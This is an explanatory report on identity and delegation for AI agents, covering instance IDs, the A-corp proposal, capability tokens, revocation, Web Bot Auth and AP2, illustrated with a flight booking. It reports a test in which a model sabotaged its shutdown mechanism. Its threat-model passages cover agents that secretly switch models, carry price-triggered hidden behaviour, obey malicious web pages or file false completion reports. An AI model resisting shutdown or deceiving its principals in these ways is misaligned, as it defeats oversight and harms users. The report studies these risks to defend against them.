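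Her concern applies to instance IDs. McGuinness requires each ID to be unique across every client that an issuer serves, and to stay the same while the instance exists. If one instance books Maya's flight, reserves her hotel and orders her prescription, all three companies could receive the same ID and match their records. The privacy risk is greatest when an assistant runs for months under a single ID. Giving each task its own instance would make matching records much harder. It would also help investigators, because each ID would refer to one job for one customer.

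### Why agents are hard to count

An instance ID works if somebody has already decided what counts as one instance. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that this decision is often the hard part. They want courts to be able to establish which AI caused a harm.

The paper begins with a story set in 2030. A man lets an assistant improve his slow home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist. A log identifies the agent that approved the route by a name and build number, but nobody will admit to running it.

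Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might need. "Thin" identity connects an action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity divides the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved. They want thick identity because an owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, and fining an owner who took reasonable care won't prevent much harm.

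Thick identity is hard to apply to AI agents because software can be copied, divided and replaced in ways that people can't. A company can copy a model's weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or the whole conversation so far. If two copies each keep part of the memory, it is unclear which one is the original. A single job may involve models from four companies. An agent may also get new weights one month and new instructions the next, until nothing of the first version remains. Observers can't determine identity from behavior, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

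To show why the number of agents matters, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, nothing deters her. If the twins share all their goals, either will gladly take the blame while the other carries on. The law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, and fingerprints wouldn't show which case applied. A private key has the same limitation, since it shows who can sign but not what they want.

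There is a little experimental evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-concern to their copies. That is a lot to conclude from one sentence added to the prompt, which may simply have made the scene more dramatic, but the result suggests that "the agent" need not mean a single running program.

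### A company that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues propose avoiding the counting problem by creating a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AIs run it, and people named in a public record own it. It can hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and it has a unique number like a company's registration number.

An A-corp acts only through keys. One or more AIs receive an owner key, which authorizes anything the A-corp may legally do. They use it to issue narrower tokens to others. In the story about the slow internet, one copy of the assistant might be allowed to inspect settings but not change them, while another could approve purchases up to $100. A bank would verify the signature and the token's limits, but it wouldn't need to know whether the AI that signed today is the one that signed yesterday. If something went wrong, investigators could follow the tokens back to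 the owner key and the human owners.

The A-corp would be liable for everything done with its credentials, even if a sub-agent had exceeded its role. On this account, thick identity would also emerge from this arrangement. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so the holder of the owner key has a strong reason to share control only with AIs that share its goals. A-corps whose holders choose badly will waste their assets and go bankrupt. The survivors should behave like single agents with consistent goals, even though outsiders don't know how many AIs are involved.

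The proposal gives clear answers in three cases that the instance drafts find awkward, though the answers aren't always good ones.

Suppose an intruder copies the owner key of trip-agent's A-corp and buys twelve tickets. Under a rule that attributes every credentialed act to the A-corp, it has to pay for them. The airline gets its money, and the A-corp has a strong incentive to guard the key. But the law penalizes the A-corp for what the intruder's AI did, while that AI suffers no penalty. The signatures also can't establish which holder of the key is the rightful one, and each could revoke tokens the other had issued. A stolen token for purchases up to $100 would do far less damage, because the owner key's holder could cancel it.

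Suppose the travel company copies trip-agent together with its memory and owner key, then tells one copy to find the lowest fares and the other to avoid changes of plane. They remain one A-corp, which helps the airline because a court doesn't have to decide which is the original. If the copies' goals conflict, though, they may compete to spend the same money. Arbel and colleagues expect a prudent holder to give a copy narrow permissions until it has earned broader ones, and expect bankruptcy to remove holders that don't. Bankruptcies also leave customers unpaid. By default the human owners would lose only what they had invested, although courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud or a badly underfunded A-corp.

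Finally, suppose the company replaces trip-agent's language model. The A-corp keeps its number, contracts and debts, so Maya can still claim a refund for the €612 ticket. But the airline gets no warning that an agent with a good record now runs on a different model. McGuinness also lets an instance keep its ID after such a change, but requires the issuer to provide fresh evidence before the instance obtains new tokens under the profile. If an instance renews an old token without sending new evidence, though, the login server repeats the old information, and the airline may keep seeing the old model's name.

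An A-corp would add little thin identity to Maya's booking. The travel company is already a legal person with an address and a bank account, so a key that reliably belongs to it gives her somebody to sue. An A-corp would be more useful when an agent acts for an anonymous owner or controls money that the owner wants to keep separate. The proposal's account of thick identity depends on AIs that care what assets they will have next month, but Replica 2 may exist for only one afternoon. Arbel and colleagues argue that any competent goal-seeking system responds to costs, and they offer sceptics an online simulation in which language models face changing legal penalties. The simulation tests whether a model takes account of an immediate penalty, which is much easier than looking after a company.

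### Four layers of identity

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) try to measure what Arbel and colleagues avoid measuring. Their ABCD framework combines four kinds of evidence and relies on decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which an agent derives from its own public key without asking a central registrar. The table applies the framework's layers to Maya's replicas.

| Layer | What it records | Could it tell replica 2 from replica 3? |
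|---|---|---|
| A: algorithmic fingerprint | A hash of the model, and where the model came from | No, because they use the same model |
| B: behavioural fingerprint | How the agent performs over time | Probably not, unless one starts to behave differently |
| C: cryptographic identity | A DID and its key | Yes, if each has its own key |
| D: delegation | A time-limited link to a responsible human | Only if each replica has its own grant |

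Layers A and B address a different danger, in which an attacker could register an honest agent, let it build a good reputation and then secretly switch to a malicious model under the same key and DID. Ramil and colleagues have a verifier compare the agent's behaviour with its registered model, which can reveal the switch even if the agent's credential issuer is compromised.

This depends heavily on layer B. Ramil and colleagues leave trusted hardware out of their design so that it works on ordinary machines. Without such hardware, a dishonest operator could keep publishing the old model's hash while running a new one, and only the new model's behaviour could reveal the switch. A model that acted normally until a fare exceeded €600 would leave very little to detect. Honest changes could also cause false alarms, for instance if the travel company told trip-agent to prefer direct flights. A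 company that rents its model over the network doesn't have the weights to hash.

Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can copy models with almost no effort and register any number of valid DIDs. Their separate layers make it harder to confuse one claim with another. A thousand agents with the same model hash and a thousand different DIDs might be a thousand independent customers' assistants or one person's botnet. Layer D distinguishes the two cases if somebody reliable has checked the humans behind the grants. But a clone with a copied key and the same model would match its original on the first three layers until it started to behave differently, so the framework still depends on each agent keeping its key private.

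### Estonia's codes for agents

Estonia may have to decide what counts as one agent in an official register. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, approved a proposal to give AI agents digital identities, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). Each agent would act for a person or company, and its powers could be limited to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending within a set amount. In a release quoted in Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity*, the government promises that agents' actions will be "both verifiable and auditable".

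An agent in Estonia currently can't legally sign or authenticate as itself, so it has to borrow a person's entire digital identity, as Bug.hr's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente* explains. This lets the agent impersonate that person across the many public and private services that accept the Estonian digital ID. Giving the agent a separate code with its own limits would be a clear improvement.

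In *Built for Delegation*, a personal account rather than a statement of policy, Ilves (2026) writes that Estonia would extend its existing systems for identity and delegated authority to agents without making them legal persons. He rejects some newspapers' reports that the country was about to give agents legal rights. On this reading, an Estonian code would be much more modest than an A-corp, which could own property and be sued.

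The announcement doesn't specify which agent gets the code. If Maya were Estonian, the code could belong to the travel company's trip-agent as a whole, and all its customers would share it. Or it could belong to trip-agent acting for Maya, so that she could cancel it without affecting anyone else. The second reading fits the promise of limited powers better, because her €400 limit doesn't apply to other customers. Either way, all three replicas could share one code, and an investigator would still need an instance ID to find replica 2. Bug.hr reports that Michal gave no start date and didn't explain who would be liable when an agent with a code makes a mistake.

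## Tokens that agents can narrow and pass on without a central server

An instance ID helps the airline identify the agent that placed an order. When trip-agent hands the payment to pay-agent, it also needs a way to give pay-agent less authority than its own. With token exchange, trip-agent would ask the airline's login server for a narrower token at each handover. An agent that starts twenty helpers in a minute would send twenty requests, and the helpers couldn't begin work while the server was down.

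Capability tokens can remove that step. *CAPMAS* (2026), a paper on delegation among agents, describes them as tokens that encode what they permit as well as who holds them. In the designs below, a holder can add a restriction to a token, which engineers call attenuation, and pass on the result without contacting anyone.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, that consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a single checksum. The checksum is an HMAC, a message authentication code built on a hash function. A macaroon uses the result of each HMAC as the key for the next.

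Suppose flight 217 costs €380. The airline gives trip-agent a macaroon for any flight up to €400. Trip-agent narrows it to flight 217 and sends it to pay-agent. Pay-agent narrows it to one payment of €380 and sends it to a short-lived helper, which places the order. The chain looks like this:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "b7f0-19c2")                       identifier
s1 = HMAC(s0, "price <= EUR 400")                added by the airline
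s2 = HMAC(s1, "flight = 217")                    added by trip-agent
s3 = HMAC(s2, "price = EUR 380, order = 77c1")   added by pay-agent
```

Only the airline knows the secret *K*. Each recipient gets the identifier, the caveats in readable form and the latest checksum, so trip-agent receives s1, pay-agent s2 and the helper s3. Anyone with s2 can compute s3, but the HMAC can't be reversed to recover s2 from s3. If the helper deleted the last caveat, it would have to present s2, which it never received.

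When the order arrives, the airline uses the identifier to find *K*, recomputes all four values and compares the last one with the checksum in the token. It then tests the caveats against the order. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post by the hosting company Fly.io, explains that every caveat must pass on its own, so adding one can only weaken a token.

| What the helper tries | Checksum | Caveats | Result |
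|---|---|---|---|
| Orders flight 217 for €380 | Matches | All pass | Accepted |
| Orders flight 217 for €450 | Matches | Both price caveats fail | Rejected |
| Deletes both price caveats and orders for €450 | Doesn't match | Not reached | Rejected |
| Adds "price <= EUR 500" and orders for €450 | Matches | The older price caveats still fail | Rejected |

The token can't record how often it has been used, so the order number limits it to a single payment only if the airline keeps a record that it has already accepted 77c1.

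Attenuation also restricts only the copy that an agent passes on. Trip-agent still has s1, so an attacker who takes over trip-agent can book any flight up to €400. The checksum doesn't show who added each caveat either, so the airline can't tell whether pay-agent or trip-agent wrote "flight = 217". Macaroons are bearer tokens, but Birgisson and colleagues allow a caveat that requires the holder to sign with a particular private key, which would give the airline a name to log.

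They acknowledge another drawback of their design. As with any MAC, whoever has the secret needed to verify a macaroon can also make one. If the airline shared *K* with a ticket agency so that the agency could check Maya's token, the agency could issue itself a token with no price limit. The airline can avoid this by doing all the checking itself, but that doesn't help a hotel or a bank that wants to check a grant from someone else.

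### Biscuit

Birgisson and colleagues also sketch a public-key version, and Biscuit, a later open token format, works similarly. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a paper on offline identity, describes a Biscuit as a sequence of signed blocks that a verifier can evaluate locally.

The airline signs the first block with its private key. The block contains the €400 limit and a fresh public key, and trip-agent receives the matching private key along with the token. Trip-agent uses that private key to sign a second block, which contains "flight = 217" and another fresh public key. It then gives pay-agent the token and the second private key, but keeps the first.

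A verifier starts with only the airline's public key. It uses that key to check the first block, which contains the public key for checking the second, and continues this way to the last block. Pay-agent could not remove trip-agent's block and use the rest of the token, because that would require the first private key, which trip-agent never sent. A hotel could do all these checks without being able to issue a token in the airline's name.

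Restrictions in Biscuit tokens are written in Datalog, a small logic language. Maya's limit could be `check if price($p), $p <= 400`, where the verifier supplies the order's price as `$p`. As with caveats, a later block can add checks but can't cancel earlier ones.

Speed was the main reason to prefer macaroons in 2014. On Birgisson and colleagues' test server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. The public-key version would also need a new RSA key pair for each handover, which took 54 milliseconds to create. The difference matters less for AI agents now, because newer signature schemes are much faster and an agent already spends seconds waiting for its language model.

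### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds the Agent Identity Protocol around these tokens. Biscuit defines a token but doesn't specify how to find an agent's public key or how to attach the token to a request, so AIP adds both. A long-lived agent has a name under its company's web domain, where verifiers can fetch its keys, and a short-lived helper can use its public key as its name. AIP specifies where the token goes in MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests.

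AIP tokens come in two forms. The compact form is a signed JWT for a single handover. Trip-agent can't narrow it, because any change would break the signature, and converting it to the other form requires a new token from the issuer. The chained form is a Biscuit in which each agent signs its block with its own key. For Maya's booking, the chain might contain:

| Block | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
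| 0: authority | Maya's own software | Search and book, at most €400, at most three handovers |
| 1: delegation | Trip-agent | To pay-agent: book flight 217, at most €400 |
| 2: delegation | Pay-agent | To the helper: book flight 217, at most €380 |
| 3: completion | The helper | Completed, €380 spent, digest of the receipt |

Unlike the caveats in a macaroon, these blocks identify the agents that wrote them. Each delegation must also include a reason, such as "pay for flight 217". Verifiers must reject a token with a blank reason, but they can't check whether a stated reason is true.

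The optional completion block can record a digest of the result, the cost and the computing resources used, which puts the outcome in the same token as the permission. By default, the agent that did the work reports on itself. If the helper paid €450 and wrote €380, the signature would prove only that the helper made the claim. Prakash therefore allows the delegating agent or an outside party to check the result and sign as well. The airline's signature would be the most useful to Maya, since the airline knows what it charged.

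Prakash describes a budget in AIP as a ceiling for each token and leaves running totals to the surrounding software. In his account of a tool call, the verifier checks only that the declared budget isn't negative. The standard Datalog template compares a number with the ceiling, but it would stop a €450 order only if the airline put the order's real price into the check. AIP has a "budget exceeded" error code, so Prakash evidently expects verifiers to do something like this, but the airline would have to make sure its own software did.

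### What Prakash measured

Prakash wrote the protocol in both Rust and Python and timed it on one Apple laptop chip.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifying a compact token, average of 1,000 runs | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Verifying a chained token with five delegations, 100 runs | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Size | 356 bytes for a compact token; about 340 to 380 bytes for each delegation block |
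| Extra time for an MCP tool call, 100 calls | 0.22 ms compact, 0.18 ms chained |
| Two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 runs | 2.35 ms of 2,749 ms, or 0.086% |

These numbers support the claim that the cryptography adds little delay. The 2.35 milliseconds is more informative than the 0.086%, which is so small mainly because the two model calls took 2.7 seconds. The tool calls never left the machine, so the results leave out the delay when an airline fetches an unfamiliar company's keys over the internet.

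Oddly, Python verifies compact tokens more slowly than Rust but chained tokens faster. Prakash's explanation is that the Rust library evaluates the Datalog more thoroughly. Less thorough evaluation in Python would be a little worrying in a security check, although both versions accepted and rejected the same tokens in his compatibility tests.

He also designed and ran the 600 adversarial tests, and AIP rejected every attempt. There were six attacks, each repeated 100 times:

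- using a tool outside the granted scope
- delegating more often than the limit allows
- presenting an expired token
- presenting a token signed with the wrong key
- leaving the reason for a delegation blank
- altering a character in the token

Prakash also ran the same attacks on a system without signatures, which stopped none of them, and on plain JWTs, which stopped four of the six kinds. The plain JWTs had no rule against the other two, excessive delegation and blank reasons. A developer could add a depth limit to a JWT, as AIP's compact form does.

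Repeating an attack 100 times adds little evidence when the software applies the same fixed rule each time. The 600 rejections are good evidence that the code follows its specification in six situations, but much weaker evidence that no other attack would work. Prakash didn't test a stolen private key, a copied token that hadn't expired, a grant that Maya had withdrawn, an agent that obeys a malicious web page while staying within its scope, or a false completion report. He lists most of these in his threat model as problems that AIP doesn't prevent. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a competing protocol, adds that AIP's single-issuer design wouldn't detect an operator widening an agent's capabilities.

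### Proposals from DeepMind and Accenture

*AIP* appeared in March 2026, a month after *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind. The earlier paper describes how agents should hand tasks to each other and proposes delegation capability tokens. Prakash says these tokens build on macaroons but have no published protocol or code.

Under their rule, an agent handing over a sub-task passes on only the strict subset of resources that the sub-task needs. The permission should cover specific operations, such as reading certain rows of a database. They also suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. Pay-agent, for example, might be able to make a payment but be poor at judging which outside firm to trust with one, so it would have to ask an external verifier before delegating further. AIP's limit on the number of handovers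 is much cruder, because it applies regardless of who the recipients are.

Subramanian and Sengupta's *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (September 2026) proposes a design based on two web standards, decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials. Some DIDs contain the agent's public key, while others point to an entry in a directory that holds it. A verifiable credential could state, for example, that Maya belongs to a frequent-flyer programme. With a suitable signature scheme, she could prove her membership without revealing her birth date or giving the airline and the hotel a shared value they could use to match their records.

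Subramanian and Sengupta of Accenture Labs give their own travel example. A user in Los Angeles wants a trip to Paris for two and signs a $5,000 token for an agent called Atlas. Atlas gives a flight agent a $1,500 token that lets it reserve seats but not pay for them. Once the user approves the full plan, Atlas revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones for exact amounts.

This would suit Maya well, though she would have to give one more approval. She would see "flight 217, €380" before any agent could spend her money, and a mistake such as reading the limit as €400 per leg would show up in the price.

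The keys stay in a wallet, a separate program that signs for the agents and keeps the keys away from the language model, as AIMS also requires. The wallet gives the same message for every refusal, because different messages would help an attacker work out its rules. But the user needs a signing key, and services must already know her public key. South and colleagues' delegation token has the same practical difficulty. Subramanian and Sengupta report no tests of the design.

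Prakash objects that most DIDs rely on a blockchain, but this design instead uses web domains, an ordinary public directory, and keys that serve as names. Prakash also objects that a verifier still needs some outside reason to trust a DID. That applies to this design, but also to AIP, since a key published at travel.example shows only that someone controls the domain.

### The case against OAuth, and the reply

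Prakash makes three criticisms of OAuth as a way for agents to delegate. Each organisation needs its own authorization server, and organisations can't verify each other's tokens without a prior arrangement. Token exchange produces a new token without a record of the original delegation chain. And only the server, not the holder, can narrow a token.

The point about arrangements between organisations is partly right. The IETF requirements draft *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) says that software can fetch an unknown company's keys automatically, but no protocol can remove the initial step of establishing that the keys belong to the real company. AIP helps with fetching the keys.

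The claim about missing records is too strong, because nested `act` claims can list the earlier agents, although only the server vouches for that list. Prakash is right that OAuth's published standards don't let a holder narrow a token, but several drafts now propose adding this ability.

The most detailed is Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*. He works at a company called Tenuo, and his tokens are ordinary signed JWTs. Applied to Maya's booking, the chain would be:

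```
root token      signed by the airline's login server
                flights.book: flight = any, price <= 400
                holder's key: trip-agent
derived token   signed by trip-agent
                flights.book: flight = 217, price <= 400
                holder's key: pay-agent
derived token   signed by pay-agent
                flights.book: flight = 217, price = 380
                holder's key: the helper
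```

The booking service starts with the login server's public key and works down the chain.

1. It verifies the root token's signature.

2. For each derived token, it confirms that the holder of the parent token signed it. It also compares a digest in the derived token with the parent token, so nobody can attach the derived token to a different parent.

3. It checks that each token permits no more than its parent. Niyikiza writes this as C(child) ⊆ C(parent), where C is the set of calls that a token allows.

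4. It confirms that the helper signed this particular request with its own key, and compares the order with the final token.

A €450 order fails at the last step. If pay-agent had written "price <= 450" into its token, the booking service would reject the whole chain at the third step, even for a €380 order. A macaroon with the same looser caveat would work for the €380 order, because its earlier caveats would still limit the price.

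Without the "flight = any" entry, the root token would list only the price, and trip-agent couldn't add a flight number later. Under Niyikiza's March version, once a token restricts one argument of a tool, the service must reject every argument that the token doesn't list, and derived tokens must list the same arguments.

These fixed types of restriction make it easy for two services to reach the same answer without a Datalog engine, but they are less flexible. For example, it can be very hard to determine whether one regular expression (a text pattern) is narrower than another, so the draft accepts a derived pattern only if it is identical to the parent's.

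The March version also leaves out `sub`, the field that would identify Maya. Niyikiza's reason is that any agent in the chain could write any name there. The airline would know what the helper could buy and which keys had passed the authority along, but it would need another field or its own records to learn whose authority it was. Under Reece's stricter requirements, the verifier must be able to confirm that no intermediary has changed the person's identity.

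Asor (2026) proposes a similar extension of OAuth's token formats in *Agent Delegation Chain* and hopes to merge it with Niyikiza's. In his August draft, he rejects macaroons because every verifier holds the minting key, and Biscuit because it uses a non-IETF format with its own Datalog engine. None of these documents is a standard. Niyikiza's current version is an individual draft from 15 June and expires on 17 December 2026.

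An airline that already runs OAuth would probably find Niyikiza's tokens easier to adopt than Biscuits, but AIP specifies more fully how tokens travel between agents. Prakash hasn't compared AIP with a real OAuth 2.1 system and lists this as future work. Maya's booking involves only a few handovers, so a request to the login server at each one would hardly delay it. Avoiding those requests saves much more time in a job that starts hundreds of short-lived agents.

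Neither approach helps if trip-agent has another way to access Maya's account. Reece points out that an agent may also have the user's own password or an open session. Even if pay-agent's token is securely limited to €380, trip-agent could still buy the €612 ticket through the airline's website.

### When Maya changes her mind

If Maya withdraws her approval at 09:05, a booking service that doesn't contact anyone won't know and will still accept the helper's token at 09:14. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation under these conditions "extremely hard or even impossible".

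Each handover adds to the problem because it creates a new token without cancelling the previous one. After Niyikiza posted his draft to the OAuth group's mailing list, Neil Madden (2026) asked what would stop an agent from replaying a parent token to the agent that had sent it. Pay-agent can't use trip-agent's token at the airline because it lacks trip-agent's key, but it might send the token back to trip-agent, which has the key, with a new request.

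Macaroons make revocation easy. The airline issued the token and is the only party that can verify it, so deleting *K* from its database disables trip-agent's macaroon and every copy derived from it. Tomašev and colleagues want a system to invalidate tokens across a whole chain as soon as an agent behaves suspiciously, and a macaroon can do that within a single service. Because verification requires the issuer's secret, each check happens where somebody can look up whether the grant still exists. Prakash counts this requirement as a defect, and it is one when several companies have to check a token.

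When other companies verify the token, news of the withdrawal has to reach them somehow.

| Method | Who goes online | When the withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | The agent, to renew | When the current token expires |
| Fresh proof that the grant is still valid | The agent, before it orders | When its last proof expires |
| Downloaded list of revoked tokens | The verifier, in the background | At the next download |
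| Check of every parent token | The verifier, once for each link | Immediately |
| Cryptographic accumulator | The verifier, to fetch a current value | At the next fetch |

AIP's first version relies on short token lifetimes. An agent's identity document can give the address of a revocation list, but Prakash's reference code doesn't enforce checking it. He recommends a lifetime of less than an hour, so a token issued at 09:00 might work until nearly 10:00. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest five minutes. That limit has to apply to the root token. Otherwise, trip-agent could keep signing new five-minute tokens for its helpers long after Maya had cancelled. Trip-agent would then contact the server every five minutes for a new root token, which is still far less traffic than a request for each helper.

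Birgisson and colleagues' "third-party caveats" require the agent to fetch proof from another service. The airline could use such a caveat to require a recent statement from a revocation service. The caveat contains a new key in two encrypted copies, one for the revocation service and one for the airline. The helper asks the service whether Maya's grant still stands and receives the statement as a small macaroon made with that key. The airline decrypts its own copy of the key and verifies the statement without contacting the service. The statement can expire within seconds, but the helper can't place an order without reaching the service.

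A downloaded list can miss recent withdrawals. If the booking service fetched its copy at 09:04, it would miss Maya's withdrawal, while a copy from 09:10 would include it. Reece wants every verifier to set a maximum age for the list and to "fail safe" when its copy is older. With a limit of five minutes, the copy from 09:04 would be too old at 09:14, and the service would refuse the order. If the list's server went down for long enough, the service would refuse everybody else's orders too.

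An accumulator replaces the list with one short value that represents all valid tokens, and each token carries a proof that it belongs to the set. Subramanian and Sengupta list it as an option but warn that the cryptography is complex to manage. The accumulator saves space but doesn't remove the delay, because the airline still has to fetch the latest value.

They conclude that a network check is worth the extra time in most cases. For purchases this seems clearly right, because one more request takes a fraction of a second, and the same delay that lets Maya's cancelled order through would let a thief use a stolen token. As Reece notes, the check also reduces privacy, since the organisation that answers it learns when and where the agent is acting.

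The two kinds of design can also work together. A September version of Asor's draft in the IETF's archive describes a design that combines offline narrowing with online revocation. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a July draft based on token exchange, offers revocation that spreads through a chain in real time. Trip-agent could divide the search among its helpers with tokens that nobody has to look up, and the airline could check Maya's grant once, just before charging her card. If the check gets no answer, the airline can hold the seat on flight 217 for ten minutes and try again.

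## Signed web requests and purchase mandates: Web Bot Auth and Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The tokens described so far help the airline only if it already trusts whoever issued them. But an agent looking for a cheap flight also visits sites that have no arrangement with the travel company. Two newer schemes are meant for these sites. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its web requests so that a site can recognize it on later visits. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent present signed evidence of what its user agreed to buy.

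### What an agent signs in a web request

Sites usually recognize automated visitors by their internet addresses or by the User-Agent header, a line of text that names the program. Anyone can copy that line, and a cloud address may belong to a hosting company that rents it to someone else. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose that automated visitors sign their requests instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

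Their draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures, the standard that WIMSE also uses to protect the contents of an order. The program writes out the parts of the request it wants to protect as lines of text and signs that text. For a fare search, trip-agent might sign this (simplified):

```
@method          GET
@authority       www.airline.example         the site
@path            /fares
signature-agent  "https://travel.example"    where to find the key
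created          1791364440                  09:14:00 UTC
expires          1791364500                  09:15:00 UTC
keyid            "k7Qd..."                   fingerprint of the key
tag              "web-bot-auth"
```

Signing the method and path is optional, and the signature doesn't cover the request body unless the agent adds a digest of it. If trip-agent signed only the required parts, anyone who saw the signature could attach it to a different request to the airline until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, but that is long enough for an employee to copy the signature from a log and reuse it.

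The airline finds the key in four steps.

1. It reads the address `https://travel.example` in the request.

2. It fetches a list of public keys from a fixed location at that address, unless it already has a recent copy.

3. It picks the key that matches the fingerprint, verifies the signature and checks the times.

4. It records the address that supplied the key, and can then set a rate limit or other policy for that address.

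Neither company has to register with the other first.

### Whose signature it is

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the request, but not "who operates the Agent," so it doesn't prove that the travel company sent it. Prosopo (2026), a vendor's blog post, makes a stronger claim, describing the result as a cryptographic answer to the question of which agent sent the request.

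As with the keys that AIP fetches from web domains, the airline has to learn from another source that `travel.example` belongs to the travel company. If the address were `cheap-fares-4471.example`, registered yesterday, the airline could only recognize the same unknown operator when it returned. An operator with a bad reputation can also move to a new address. The scheme is therefore much better for listing agents to admit than for listing agents to block.

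None of the required fields identifies replica 2 or Maya. The travel company could give each replica its own key, but the airline wouldn't know which fingerprint belonged to which replica, and the fingerprints would change whenever the company replaced the keys. Meunier and Major leave user authentication and delegation out of the protocol. They also warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person. Trip-agent could sign an extra header with Maya's name in it, but the airline would have no evidence beyond the signer's claim that Maya was involved.

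A similar limit applies if trip-agent works through a remote browser service. Trip-agent and the browser can both sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover trip-agent's. The airline then has evidence that the browser forwarded a request carrying trip-agent's signature, but no evidence that trip-agent authorized the browser to act for it.

The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The travel company can remove the key from its list, but sites will keep accepting the key until they refresh their copies of the list. In the draft's sample directory, a copy stays valid for a day. A thief who took the key at 09:14 on Wednesday could still use it at some sites on Thursday morning.

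### AP2's current version and steward

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Around the same time, it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the transfer should keep AP2 independent of any one platform. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026), the Alliance has set up one working group for agent authentication and another for payments. Mastercard contributed its own framework, Verifiable Intent. In late August 2026, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2.

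A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of what a user has authorized. Version 0.1 had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment, and many descriptions of AP2 still use those names. Version 0.2 has two, a Checkout Mandate that shows the merchant what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate that shows the payment companies what it may pay. Either can be closed, covering one particular purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent will make later.

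| Role in AP2 | Task | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product and prepares the mandates | Trip-agent |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user a mandate and obtains consent | A confirmation screen on Maya's phone |
| Merchant | Signs the checkout and verifies the Checkout Mandate | The airline |
| Credential provider | Verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token | Maya's digital wallet |
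| Merchant payment processor | Confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment | The airline's card processor |

The trusted surface must not use a language model. Otherwise, a tricked model could show Maya one price and have her sign another.

### What Maya signs at the time of purchase

Suppose Maya has her phone in her hand when trip-agent finds flight 217 for €380.

1. The airline signs a checkout that contains the flight and the price.

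2. Trip-agent asks Maya's wallet which cards she can use, chooses one, and drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate.

3. The trusted surface shows Maya the details. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.

4. The wallet verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a token for this purchase.

5. The airline compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed. Its processor confirms that the token belongs to that checkout, and both return signed receipts.

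Both mandates contain the same digest:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = *H*(checkout signed by the airline)

If someone attached Maya's payment approval to a different ticket, the digests wouldn't match.

AP2 has two models for producing the signature in step 3. In one, Maya's device signs with a digital credential from an issuer that the wallet and airline trust. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after Maya consents on its confirmation screen. The company's key is easier to set up, but in a dispute the evidence of Maya's consent would come from the company whose agent placed the order.

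### What Maya signs in advance

The main addition in version 0.2, according to the FIDO Alliance, is support for purchases when the user isn't present. Before going into a meeting, Maya could approve these two open mandates (simplified):

```
OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
{
 "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
 "constraints": [
   { "type": "payment.amount_range",
     "currency": "EUR", "max": 40000 },        EUR 400.00 in cents
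   { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": (the airline) },
   { "type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "c81e..." } digest of the mandate below
 ],
 "cnf": (trip-agent's public key),
 "exp": 1791365400                             09:30 UTC
}

OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
{
 "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
 "constraints": [
   { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
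     "allowed": (the airline) },
   { "type": "checkout.line_items",
     "items": [ { "id": "ticket", "quantity": 1,
       "acceptable_items": (flight 217, flight 305) } ] }
 ],
 "cnf": (trip-agent's public key),
 "exp": 1791365400
}
```

When trip-agent chooses a flight, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them together with Maya's open ones. The wallet, and the card network if it takes part, must check the price and payee against her limits. The airline must check the flight and the merchant. A thief who copied the open mandates couldn't use them without trip-agent's private key.

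The airline doesn't need the Payment Mandate, so it doesn't have to learn that Maya would pay up to €400. This helps protect her from an airline that might otherwise raise a €290 fare to €399. The protection would be weaker if the airline processed its own card payments, because the same company would then receive both mandates.

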